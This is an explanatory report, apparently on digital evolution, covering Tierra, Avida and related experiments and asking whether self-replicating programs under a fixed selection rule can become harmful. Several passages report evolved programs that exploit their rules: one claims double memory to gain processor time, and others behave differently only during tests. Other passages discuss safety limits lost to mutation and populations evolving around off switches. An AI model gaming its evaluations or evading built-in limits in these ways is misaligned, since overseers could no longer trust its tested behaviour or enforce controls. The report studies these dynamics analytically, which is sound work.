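# Self-replicating and evolving programs under a fixed selection rule, and whether they become harmful

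## Copying, variation and selection in a computer

In digital evolution, software copies programs or other coded designs with small changes, and a rule determines which copies are copied again. Biologists use it to study evolution under controlled conditions, and engineers use it to search for designs. Newcomers to the field may ask whether programs that copy themselves, vary, and face selection by one simple rule can become dangerous.

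Whether these programs become harmful depends on what the selection rule rewards and on who controls the copying. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this argument in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and says selection alone does not make AI systems selfish or dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Weighing these claims requires defining some terms first, partly because "fixed", "drift" and "harm" each have more than one meaning here.

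### The ingredients

Short lists of what evolution by natural selection requires go back to Darwin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds that nearly all of them include variation, heredity and differences in fitness. None of these requires DNA. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, point out that replication in a computer can be as simple as copying a data structure in memory, and variation as simple as randomly changing parts of it.

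Replication means making a new copy. Heredity means that the copy resembles its parent, because it carries the parent's genome, the heritable code of an evolving program. Variation means that copies differ, through random changes (mutation) or through the mixing of two parents' genomes (recombination). Selection means that some variants leave more copies than others because of how they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that unequal reproduction rates alone do not show that the differences between variants caused the inequality.

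Fitness is the expected number of copies a variant leaves, relative to its competitors. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. If a variant starts as one program in a thousand and leaves 1.1 copies for every one its rivals leave, then after 100 generations the ratio of its numbers to theirs has grown by a factor of 1.1 to the power 100, or about 13,800. Ignoring chance, it then makes up 93% of the population.

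A genome can be a text file instead of program code, as long as copies inherit it and its contents affect how many more copies are made. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count prompts, stored memories and tools among the things an AI agent might pass on.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search method in which outside software scores candidates, copies the better ones and alters the copies. Suppose an engineer wants a stable gait for a legged robot, an example from Lehman and colleagues. Each candidate is a controller, which in the simplest case is a list of numbers that determines how the legs move. With a population of 100, one generation runs as follows.

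1. The software loads each controller into a simulated robot and lets the robot walk.
2. It gives each controller a score from a fitness function, a formula that the designer has written. Here the score is the distance covered before the robot falls.
3. It chooses parents. Under truncation selection, which *Exploiting Genomic Knowledge in Optimising Molecular Breeding Programmes* describes, the best-scoring percentage become parents and the others leave nothing.
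4. It copies the parents and changes a few numbers in each copy at random. Many versions also splice two parents together.
5. The new controllers replace the old ones, and the software returns to step 1.

McKinley, Cheng and colleagues (2008) outline the same cycle in *Harnessing Digital Evolution* and note that evolutionary methods have sometimes produced patentable designs. The controllers take no part in the copying. A controller that topples at the first step leaves no offspring because the software doesn't select it for copying, much as a horse breeder doesn't breed from a slow horse.

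The International Society for Artificial Life suggests telling this apart from self-replication by asking whether a mutation could leave the thing unable to copy itself. A mutation could not do that to the robot controllers, because they never had the ability to copy themselves.

### One generation of self-replicators

A self-replicator is a program that copies itself. When a few hundred of them share one computer's memory, the cycle of copying, variation and selection looks different.

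1. The surrounding system gives each program a slice of processor time.
2. Each program runs its own instructions. If they work, they read the program's code and write it into another stretch of memory.
3. Copying errors, or random changes to memory, make some of the new programs differ from their parents.
4. Memory is finite, so each new copy overwrites another program or takes space that the system has cleared by deleting one.
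5. Parents and offspring go on running side by side. No bell rings at the end of a generation, which here just means the time a typical program needs to copy itself.

In Tierra, the system Ray built and describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, programs compete for processor time, which he likens to energy, and memory, which he likens to raw material. A variant that copies itself sooner or more reliably leaves more descendants, without anyone scoring the programs. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), the average copying time fell to 41 seconds, 23% of its starting value, over the course of 500 competing programs, although no line of the software set speed as a goal.

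Even the first copier need not come from a programmer. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, joined pairs of them end to end, ran each pair as a single program and split the result in two. A self-replicator S that meets any other string F turns it into a second S:

S + F → 2S

The other string serves as space to write on. Stable self-replicators appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

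The genetic algorithm has a written fitness function, while the self-replicators are selected only through competition for memory and processor time. In this report, "selection rule" covers both and means whatever determines which variants leave copies.

Even when the selection rule is unwritten, the designer's settings still determine a good part of what evolves. Ray (1995) describes a setting that makes each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length raised to a power p, which the designer chooses. If the work of copying grows in proportion to length L, the number of slices a program needs for one copy is proportional to L to the power (1 − p). With p at 1, length makes no difference. With p at 0, every program gets the same slice, and a program of 40 instructions copies itself in half the time that one of 80 needs, so selection favours shorter programs. With p above 1,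 it favours longer ones.

Self-replicating programs do only part of the work of copying themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that in program-based systems, most of the construction machinery is in the interpreter or virtual machine, which allocates memory, schedules programs and often supplies an instruction for dividing. Whoever runs that machine can stop the copying by switching off those services, at least while the programs stay inside it.

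### Who scores and who copies

A system can have a written score without an outside copier, and vice versa. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four types, according to whether humans assist with selection, reproduction, both or neither, and software can be sorted in a similar way.

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, removed the score and kept the outside copier. They placed small neural networks in a row of 32 cells, and each network had to balance a pole on a cart. At every time step a network had some chance of leaving a mutated copy in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. A network died when its pole fell. The first 200 or so networks lasted about 100 steps on average. A network that never dropped the pole appeared after the 300th, and its descendants soon filled the row. The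 copying mechanism belongs to the surrounding software and does not evolve, so by the mutation test these networks are not self-replicators, although Schmidgall and Hays call them that.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, describe a system that never copies programs, so copying has to arise in the programs' own code. The system does select programs by an explicit test. If a program correctly evaluates a given polynomial, its chance of being picked to interact with another program rises from 0.3 to 1, before any penalty for slow computation. Programs in Avida, an older platform, also copy themselves, and they receive extra processor time for completing tasks.

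| | Written score or test | No written score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside software does the copying | Genetic algorithm | Pole-balancing networks of Schmidgall and Hays |
| The program does its own copying | Cicala and colleagues; Avida | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues; Tierra |

Much of the argument over AI is about how far a system can move down and to the right in this table, from breeding under human control towards an open ecosystem where nobody controls reproduction.

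### Two things called a fixed directive

A program's "fixed directive" may mean either an instruction written into its own genome or the selection rule. Mutation can change an instruction in the genome like any other part of the code. The selection rule comes from the surrounding software or from limited memory, and it isn't copied with the program, so mutations in the program don't affect it.

Suppose a designer wants no program to copy itself more than once an hour. If the operating system enforces the limit, a mutant that attempts extra copies gains nothing. If the same limit is instead a line of code in each program, a mutation will eventually break that line in one of them. That program will then copy itself as fast as it can and crowd out the programs that still have the limit.

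The logic goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* summarises. The machine has three parts (A, B and C) that together do the copying, a blueprint of the whole machine, and optionally a module D that does something else. Damage to the copying parts makes the machine sterile, so the damage is not inherited, but a change that affects only D passes to every descendant. A built-in instruction that plays no part in copying is like D, and selection will preserve it only if it helps its carriers leave copies.

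Evolved genomes contain plenty of code that selection does not protect. McKinley and colleagues analysed one Avida program. Of its 85 instructions, 22 were for copying, 11 were for the task that the experimenters rewarded, one served both purposes, and the other 51 had no effect on what the program did. A safety instruction that made no difference to copying or rewards would be as unprotected as those 51. One that slowed copying would be even less likely to survive, since selection would favour mutants that had lost it.

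Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, reach a similar conclusion about physical robots that reproduce. They think it risky to rely on values placed inside individual robots and want those values checked again in every newborn. They also propose that robots reproduce only at central facilities with an off switch, which moves part of the control from the genome to the selection rule. They do not consider even that completely safe, since a population might evolve ways around it.

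### Two things called drift

Behaviour can keep changing under a fixed selection rule. Schmidgall and Hays also adapted the Atari game *Boxing*, in which a match ends when one boxer reaches 100 points or when two minutes run out. In one version, a network died as soon as its opponent had more points. At first, aggressive networks that won quickly were successful. But a quick win ended the match, after which the network could leave no more copies. Over time, under the same rule, the population filled with cautious boxers that scored only when they had to, dodged, and let the clock run down.

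If a designer had wanted a strong boxer, this would count as behavioural drift, in which a population's behaviour gradually moves away from what its designer intended, whatever the cause. Here the cause was selection, which worked exactly as the rule specified.

Genetic drift is a change in the frequency of variants through chance rather than selection, though philosophers still argue over its exact definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*. Even if two variants are equally good at leaving copies, one will sometimes leave more by chance, and in a population of 32 this can eliminate the other. Unlike selection, drift has no consistent direction, as McCoy Lab's *Genetic drift* explains.

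Genetic drift can cause behavioural drift, for instance when a harmless instruction that looks useless is lost by chance. But genetic drift and behavioural drift need different remedies. A larger population reduces the effect of chance, but it would not have brought back the aggressive boxers.

### Three kinds of harm

"Dangerous" covers outcomes of very different weight, and evidence for one of them often gets offered as evidence for another.

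The mildest harm is a useless or destructive result inside the experiment. In Schmidgall and Hays's version of *Pong*, a network died when the ball got past its paddle. The population ended up with a paddle that stayed in one spot, where the programmed opponent returned the ball forever, so neither side scored and no network died. Cicala and colleagues saw something comparable when the first successful copiers spread. The number of solved tasks fell because those programs used all 32 of their bytes for copying and had no room left for arithmetic. The experimenter loses computing time and perhaps the result they wanted.

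A more serious harm is unintended damage to other programs or to people. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that multiply until they exhaust local energy or materials, and robots bred for some task that cut up car tyres because the task needs rubber. These cases are hypothetical, and robot evolution has so far taken place mostly in simulation, but neither requires a robot to understand what it is doing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) builds a mathematical model in which AI lineages likewise have no inner objectives and do no strategic reasoning about survival. They have only inherited probabilities of acting in an aligned or a self-directed way. The model can show that the idea of harm without a goal is coherent, but not how likely such harm is, because several of its main parameters are hard to estimate, according to the paper.

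The third kind is the pursuit of a harmful goal. This report uses the phrase only for a system that represents some outcome, chooses actions because they lead to it, and finds another route when something blocks the way. Networks that parked the *Pong* paddle in that spot lasted longer and so left more copies, which explains everything Schmidgall and Hays observed without supposing that a network "wants" to live for ever. To show that a system has a goal, a researcher would have to look inside it, or change its circumstances and see whether its behaviour still tends towards the same outcome.

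## Programs that compete only to copy themselves

The simplest selection rule rewards a program only for leaving copies of itself, and researchers have run programs under it since 1953. Programs have died out, shrunk to about a quarter of their length, or lived off one another, depending on which programs could overwrite others' memory, how a program found the code it needed, and what the system deleted when memory ran out.

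### Numbers, war games and overwritten code

In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) credits Nils Aall Barricelli with the first evolution experiments on a computer. Barricelli's organisms were patterns of numbers in a row of cells. The numbers at certain neighbouring positions determined whether a number persisted to the next time step, so the numbers in a group could sustain one another. Barricelli saw such groups form spontaneously, reproduce, exchange material and parasitise other groups.

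He then made reproduction depend on skill at a simple game. When two groups competed for the same space, the software decoded each into a strategy for the game, and the winner took the space. The results were mixed, partly because parasites often infected the groups that had evolved good strategies. Taylor suspects this happened because each number reproduced separately, so it could spread through a group whether or not it helped the group play.

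In 1961 programmers at Bell Labs invented Darwin, a game in which players wrote programs that shared one memory, copied themselves and deleted their rivals' copies. A. K. Dewdney described a similar game, Core War, in *Scientific American* in 1984. Programs in both games could copy themselves, but the improvements came from the players, who rewrote their programs between matches.

Ray thinks Core War programs are unlikely ever to evolve, for reasons he gives in his account of machine languages. Some versions of Redcode, the game's language, have only ten operations, but most of these carry one or two numbers, each with a code for how to interpret it. Counting every combination as a separate instruction gives about 10<sup>11</sup> instructions, and a random change to one almost always breaks the program.

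Around 1990, Steen Rasmussen and colleagues created Core World by adding mutation to a memory of this type. They filled a long row of addresses with instructions from a set of ten or fewer and scattered pointers along it to mark where execution should proceed. An instruction could run only if its neighbourhood held enough of a simulated resource. In some experiments they planted a hand-written program that copied itself. It multiplied at first, but the copies could overwrite one another, and Taylor recounts that overwriting and mutation soon caused them to malfunction and die out.

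According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a pair of instructions, MOV and SPL, often took over Core World. MOV copies an instruction to another address, and SPL starts a new execution pointer. The pair presumably succeeded because a stray write has very little to damage in a two-instruction program. Under these conditions, selection for copying favoured the programs that were hardest to break, and any longer program was at a disadvantage however well it copied.

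### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray, a tropical plant ecologist, designed Tierra around 1990 to avoid both the fragile language and the overwriting. Tierra is a virtual computer simulated in software, so its programs are only data to the real computer running it. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Its language has 32 five-bit instructions, none with a number attached, so flipping any bit turns one valid instruction into another.

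A program in Tierra can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it requests for its offspring. When the offspring is complete, the parent executes a "divide" instruction, which ends the parent's write access to the second block and gives the offspring its own processor. Any program can read or execute another program's code. Ray compares these memory rules to a semi-permeable membrane around a cell.

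The second novelty is that a jump instruction in Tierra finds its destination by matching a pattern. Most machine languages jump to a numbered address, which becomes wrong as soon as code moves. In Tierra, the jump is followed by a short pattern that Ray calls a template, written with two instructions that do nothing when executed, NOP_0 and NOP_1, as its zeros and ones. The system searches outward from the jump for the nearest complementary pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. The search generally extends 200 to 400 instructions and does not stop at the edge of the program's own block.

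Programs take turns on the processor in a circular queue. Equal turns favour short programs, but Ray could give longer programs longer turns to cancel or reverse that advantage.

Once programs occupy about 80% of memory, a routine named the reaper starts deleting them. New programs join the bottom of its list, and it always deletes the program at the top. A program moves up the list when one of its instructions fails, and down when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. The reaper therefore deletes faulty programs early and most of the others eventually, as they age. Deleting a program frees its memory but leaves its code there until another program writes over it.

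Variation comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips a bit in the copies about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Finally, instructions occasionally misfire, so an instruction to add one may add zero or two.

Ray began each evolutionary run with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which can only copy itself. It finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a block of memory that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and divides. Forty-eight of its instructions perform no operation and serve as templates. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps in total, about 375 ancestors fill the memory to the threshold at which the reaper starts removing programs.

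### Parasites, and parasites of parasites

One flipped bit can turn the ancestor's descendants into parasites. The copying routine starts at the template 1100, and the template 1110 marks the end of the program. If a mutation changes the third digit of 1100 to a 1, the program has an end marker in its middle. It then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying routine.

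The 45-instruction offspring is a parasite that can reproduce only when an ancestor is nearby in memory. When it calls the template 1100, the search continues into the ancestor's code and finds the copying routine there. That routine uses the location and length held in the caller's registers, the small stores for a processor's working values, so it copies the parasite. Write protection doesn't prevent this, because the parasite writes only into the block it requested for its own offspring.

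The parasite spreads because it has less to copy. Ray's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, so leaving out 35 instructions saves about 350 of the ancestor's 839 steps. The parasite doesn't alter the host's code or take its processor time, and harms it only by breeding faster and taking up memory. The advantage disappears when hosts become scarce, because most parasites then find no copying routine within range. Their failed calls move them up the reaper's list, the hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as those of predators and prey do.

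A host lineage can do well by copying itself faster than the parasites or by resisting them. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which multiplied a little among them and then vanished. A 51-instruction descendant of that parasite could live among the resistant hosts. It had seven instructions in place of one of its parent's, and Ray could not determine where the seven came from.

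Hyper-parasites appeared next. Their copying routine does not return control to the program that called it. When a parasite's processor enters the routine, it passes into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop, which loads the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's location and size. From then on, the processor copies the hyper-parasite. A lineage that gains other programs' processor time this way leaves more copies than one that relies on its own, and the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

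With the parasites gone, most programs in memory were close relatives, and a shorter kind of program spread that could reproduce only next to its own kind. One of these, 61 instructions long, jumps to the end of the program just before it in memory, and execution then continues into its own beginning. This arrangement let the programs shorten their templates from four digits to three. But it also let a program of only 27 instructions sit between two of them, intercept the execution as it passed and put its own location and size in the registers. Ray calls the 61-instruction programs social and the 27-instruction ones cheaters. The sequence from the first parasite to the cheaters took about a billion steps.

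Each of these changes increased the number of copies a lineage left, given the programs already around it. No one wrote parasitism into the selection rule. Taylor objects that Ray did, in a sense, write it into the language, because parasites are less surprising given that a jump can land in another program's code. The objection is fair about the particular trick, which would have been impossible if the search had stopped at the edge of a program's block. It's less convincing about parasitism in general, since Barricelli had seen parasites decades earlier in a system with no templates or copying routines.

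Ray filled a memory with programs of 20 different sizes, turned mutation off and let them compete for 30 million steps. Eight sizes survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Communities that contained parasites could also keep evolving without mutation. Ray thinks this is probably because parasites execute living, dead and half-finished code, and so shuffle fragments of it into new programs.

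### Twenty-two instructions

When all programs got turns of equal length, selection also shortened the ones that copied themselves without help. Ray compared eight mutation rates. At the two highest, where every program or every second program mutated in each generation, communities often died out. At one mutation per four generations, genomes shrank fastest without the community dying out, reaching 22 to 30 instructions in as few as 300 million steps.

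The shortest full self-replicator had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, a 5.75-fold improvement. It marked places in its code with one do-nothing instruction instead of four, and its copying loop took six steps per instruction instead of ten.

In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ray says that he started with 80 instructions because it was "the best I could come up with", and that he had expected evolution to save perhaps five. In his own paper, Ray describes the ancestor more modestly, as a simple and not particularly clever program that he wrote to debug the simulator. A better comparison is with a computer science student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also in *Out of Control*, who had seen Ray's explanation of the 22-instruction program and tried to rebuild it by hand, but got no lower than 31 instructions.

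Evolution did not always find the 22-instruction program either. In some runs the programs stopped shrinking at 27 instructions, and in others at 30, even with more time. Ray concludes that they had reached local optima, meaning that every available small change made them worse even though a better design existed.

In another run, Ray made each program's processor time proportional to its size, so that shorter programs would have no advantage. After 15 billion steps, he found a program with a genome of 36 instructions that requested enough memory for 72 for each offspring. The system measured size by the memory block rather than the code inside it, so the program received twice as much processor time as its 36 instructions warranted. It doubled its memory request with one extra instruction, which shifts a binary number one place to the left, and its copying loop had changed to compensate.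 The loop had also become more efficient through what programmers call unrolling. It copied three instructions on each pass, so it spent fewer steps checking whether it had finished.

Ray had intended a rule that was neutral towards length, but the rule he wrote gave programs more turns if they claimed more memory, whether or not that memory held any code. When a mutation made a program claim more, its descendants multiplied. *Out of Control* describes this program as lying about its size, but the rule explains the doubling without any deception.

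### Replicators from random code

A person wrote Tierra's first replicator. Early attempts to find out how easily one can arise without a programmer had mixed results. In the 1970s, John Holland argued mathematically that self-reproducing structures should appear in a simple artificial world. Taylor reports that when Barry McMullin programmed that world some 15 years later, it did not behave as Holland had predicted, largely because its components could not maintain their own structure. John Koza, however, found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality*.

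LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, counted the self-replicating programs in Avida, a later platform similar to Tierra. Avida's designers had supplied a hand-written ancestor because they assumed that no random search would find a replicator. The assumption seems reasonable at first, because Avida's language has 26 instructions and the chance of generating a particular 15-instruction program is therefore 26<sup>−15</sup>, or about 6 in 10<sup>22</sup>. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

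Many other sequences also copy themselves, and most of them do not need every instruction to be right. LaBar and colleagues generated and ran a billion random programs at each of three lengths. They counted a program as a replicator if it divided in time and its offspring could also reproduce. They found 6 replicators of length 8, 58 of length 15 and 106 of length 30, or 170 in 3 billion.

The 6 shortest programs copied themselves exactly. Those of length 15 and 30 made inexact copies even with mutation switched off, and their descendants were usually shorter. LaBar and colleagues therefore call these longer programs proto-replicators, which turn into proper replicators over their first generations.

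The experimenters then let each of the 170 replicators evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, with faster copying as the only advantage. Most more than doubled their fitness, but about 3% did not, and the paper calls these evolutionarily sterile. In a second test, which also rewarded logical operations, all 58 replicators of length 15 evolved at least one operation in at least one of ten attempts. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one of ten, the lowest success rate in the test. So in this language, most but not all programs that can copy themselves can also improve.

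It is harder to settle whether the programs' own activity helps create the first replicator. In the experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described earlier, where replicators took over in 40% of runs, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Takeovers happened about as often when the researchers turned mutation off, so they did not require mutation.

Few replicators were present at the start. After 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in 3 of 1,000 runs (0.3%), compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted a hand-written replicator. Even a working replicator often fails to spread, because in about half of its pairings the other program runs first and may destroy it. The researchers concluded from these comparisons that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

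Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion again in *BFF*, with two of the original researchers on the team. The 2024 experiments had detected replicators by compressing the whole memory, since memory full of copies compresses well. That method misses a replicator that appears and dies out. The new team wrote a direct test, which runs a program beside random noise, runs the result beside fresh noise, and repeats this for five steps along several separate chains. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are consistently preserved.

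They then compared the interacting programs with plain random sampling, in which nothing interacts and the computer simply generates strings until one passes.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and rewrite each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, at the frequencies that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
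| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction outperforms uniform sampling by a factor of about six. It does worse than sampling that favours instructions, which takes only the simple step of making half the bytes instructions. Each string has 64 bytes, so the value 64 makes it easier to start reading at the beginning of one program and writing at the beginning of the other.

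Sampling whole new strings changes far more bytes than interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing each byte with a probability of only 1 in 200, near the low end of what interaction causes. With the best distribution in the table, the first replicator still appeared after about 1.9 million programs. They conclude that interaction is not unusually effective at finding replicators in this system.

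Replicators can't take over without interaction, because a replicator copies itself only when it runs next to another program. When the team blocked copying steps that joined pieces of code from different sources, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the memory. Chance has to produce the first replicator, since there can be no selection for copying until one exists. Selection then determines whether it spreads. If every program can meet every other, a replicator that doubles its numbers each round needs only about 17 rounds to fill a memory of 131,072 programs.

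Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used one variant of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator. In both languages, a replicator they planted often spread, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator is an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

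### Copying and arithmetic in 32 bytes

In the system of Cicala and colleagues, programs that get their arithmetic right have more chances to interact. The system starts from 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. The programs occupy 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial. They mostly interact with their neighbours, and in 5% of cases with a program drawn from anywhere in the system. In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random.

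The first successful copiers used pairs of instructions that load two bytes and push them into the partner's memory. Without a loop, a program needs enough of these pairs to fill all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for arithmetic, so arithmetic declined as these copiers spread. Later copiers used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a stretch of memory at once and needs only a few bytes to set up. The LDIR copiers took over, and the number of solved tasks grew.

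The change to LDIR copiers also happened without the reward for arithmetic, only more slowly. LDIR copiers withstand mutation better than the early type, so more of their offspring can copy in turn, and selection for copying alone favours them. The reward sped up the change because the spare bytes left room for arithmetic. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language, a bulkier copier evolved that moved one byte at a time in a loop. It took over consistently with the reward, but without the reward the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

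Cicala and colleagues also penalized programs for the time they spent on the test by lowering their chance of interaction. Many programs evolved an instruction that stopped them once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs stopped early only during the test and kept running when they met another program and had a chance to copy themselves. They could do this because one register always holds zero during interactions but holds the input during the test, and the input is non-zero in 15 cases out of 16. A single conditional instruction accounts for the whole difference in behavior, so the difference does not show that the programs know they are under test.

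Isolated grids solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. Occasional exchange with other grids allowed solutions of easy tasks to become starting points for harder ones, but too much exchange made the results worse. The populations solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers replaced the evolved copying with a built-in copier that overwrote one program with an exact duplicate of another, so making programs evolve their own copying is a handicap if the only goal is arithmetic.

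### Where novelty ran out

Ray wanted Tierra to parallel the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and he concedes that it fell far short. Taylor reports that Ray sorted Tierra's innovations into optimisations, which make copying more efficient, and ecological solutions, which exploit or resist other programs. Both are expected under a rule that rewards only copying, and abilities unrelated to copying did not accumulate.

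Programs in long runs kept changing, but in no consistent direction. In several of Ray's long size-neutral runs, programs with 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then were replaced within one or two million steps by programs of 400 to 800 instructions. After that, the dominant size kept changing, in bursts separated by quiet periods, but Ray never saw a community leave that range. Longer programs were possible, since genomes grew past 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured large programs.

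Later, Ray and his colleagues tried to evolve programs whose parts did different jobs. They wrote an ancestor with ten parallel processes, two for reproduction and eight for sensing the surroundings. According to Taylor, the difficulty was stopping evolution from stripping such a program down to its reproductive parts. They eventually preserved the division of labour over long periods, but only after the operating system began to insert, delete and recombine pieces of code. Sensing takes processor time, so it is an advantage only if the information helps a program leave more copies.

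Researchers disagree about what was missing. Ray had argued that designs with a fitness function fixed in advance are dead ends, and that freely competing programs would invent their own ways of succeeding, which they did for a while. Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee had already built a simulated ecosystem in 1970 in which organisms competed for a material they needed for repair and reproduction. They concluded that variation and natural selection, even within an ecosystem, do not necessarily produce major evolutionary innovations. Taylor, who built a Tierra-like system called Cosmos, attributes much of the problem to the design of these worlds. The designer fixes the structure of the programs in advance, the programs can affect one another in only a few ways, and they don't compete for the material they are made of.

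More recent systems have not settled the matter. In one of the Forth experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, several kinds of replicator were still competing after 20,000 rounds, but in another the replicators kept changing while staying much the same in form. Cicala and colleagues report a ceiling on the complexity of their solutions, which they attribute partly to the 32-byte limit and partly to programs having no way to solve a task together. Knierim and colleagues consider finding a good computational counterpart to biological recombination an unsolved problem. A larger memory would remove the 32-byte limit but would not solve the other two problems.

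None of the programs in Tierra did anything useful for its designer, Ray. He acknowledged this and proposed to fix it by inserting a piece of application code into a program's genome and giving the program more processor time the better that code works.

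## Rewarding tasks as well as copying

In 1992 Christoph Adami also wanted Tierra's programs to do something useful, but he let the useful code evolve. He monitored the numbers each program read and wrote, and gave extra processor time to any program that output the sum of two of its inputs. If the bonus exceeded the time needed to compute the sum, the program could use the rest to copy itself. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida* that programs did evolve to perform a few simple tasks. Tierra limited what Adami could study, though, so in 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began building Avida.

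### A program's life in Avida

An Avida population lives in a fixed number of cells, with one program in each. Every program has its own simulated processor and memory. By default, no program can read or write another's memory, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot arise.

1. As in Tierra, the program requests memory for its offspring and copies its genome into it one instruction at a time. Now and then the copy instruction writes a random instruction instead of the right one.
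2. At any point it may also read numbers, compute with them and output a result. Avida checks the result against a list of tasks and records a reward if it is correct for one of them.
3. The program executes a "divide" instruction, and at this point Avida may insert or delete an instruction in the offspring's genome.
4. Avida places the offspring in a cell, usually a neighbouring one, and deletes any program already there.

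Rewards raise the speed of a program's processor. A program with twice the rewards of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time, and so can copy itself sooner. The new speed takes effect only when the program divides, and then applies to both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke explain that if rewards took effect immediately, a mutant that performed tasks but never divided could take up the processor time and stop replication in the whole population.

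So Avida adds a written reward to the competition between self-replicators without replacing that competition. A program that performs every task but cannot divide still leaves no offspring.

### Nine functions and their price list

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used this arrangement in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how complex features can evolve from simple ones. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions, each of which takes one or two 32-bit strings and produces another. Only one of the language's 26 instructions performs logic. It computes NAND, which gives 0 wherever both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program has to build the other functions by combining NAND steps with instructions that move data.

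| Function | The output bit is 1 when | Fewest NAND steps | Reward: speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
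| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

Performing a function multiplies a program's speed by 2 to the power of the number of NAND steps the function requires. A program gets this reward only if all 32 bits are right, and only once per function in its life. Rewards for different functions multiply, so a program that performs all nine runs 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33.5 million, times as fast as one that performs none.

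Programs also receive processor time in proportion to their length, which removes most of the advantage of being short. If a program has length L, needs E steps to make a copy, and has rewards that multiply to M, its fitness is

fitness = (L / E) × M

For the ancestor, L is 50, E is 189 and M is 1. A mutant of the same length that gains EQU but takes twice as long to copy itself would still have 16 times the ancestor's fitness.

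Each population started as 3,600 copies of that ancestor, which could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic functions. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying the ancestor introduced an average of 0.225 mutations, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest function. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations, counting a generation as the time the ancestor took to copy itself.

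### What happened when the easier functions paid nothing

When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand has 19 instructions, and the chance of drawing a particular sequence of 19 instructions at random is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

The researchers then changed which functions they rewarded and kept everything else the same. In 36 further settings, they removed the reward for one or two of the eight easier functions, covering each function and each possible pair. In the last setting, they rewarded only EQU.

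| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

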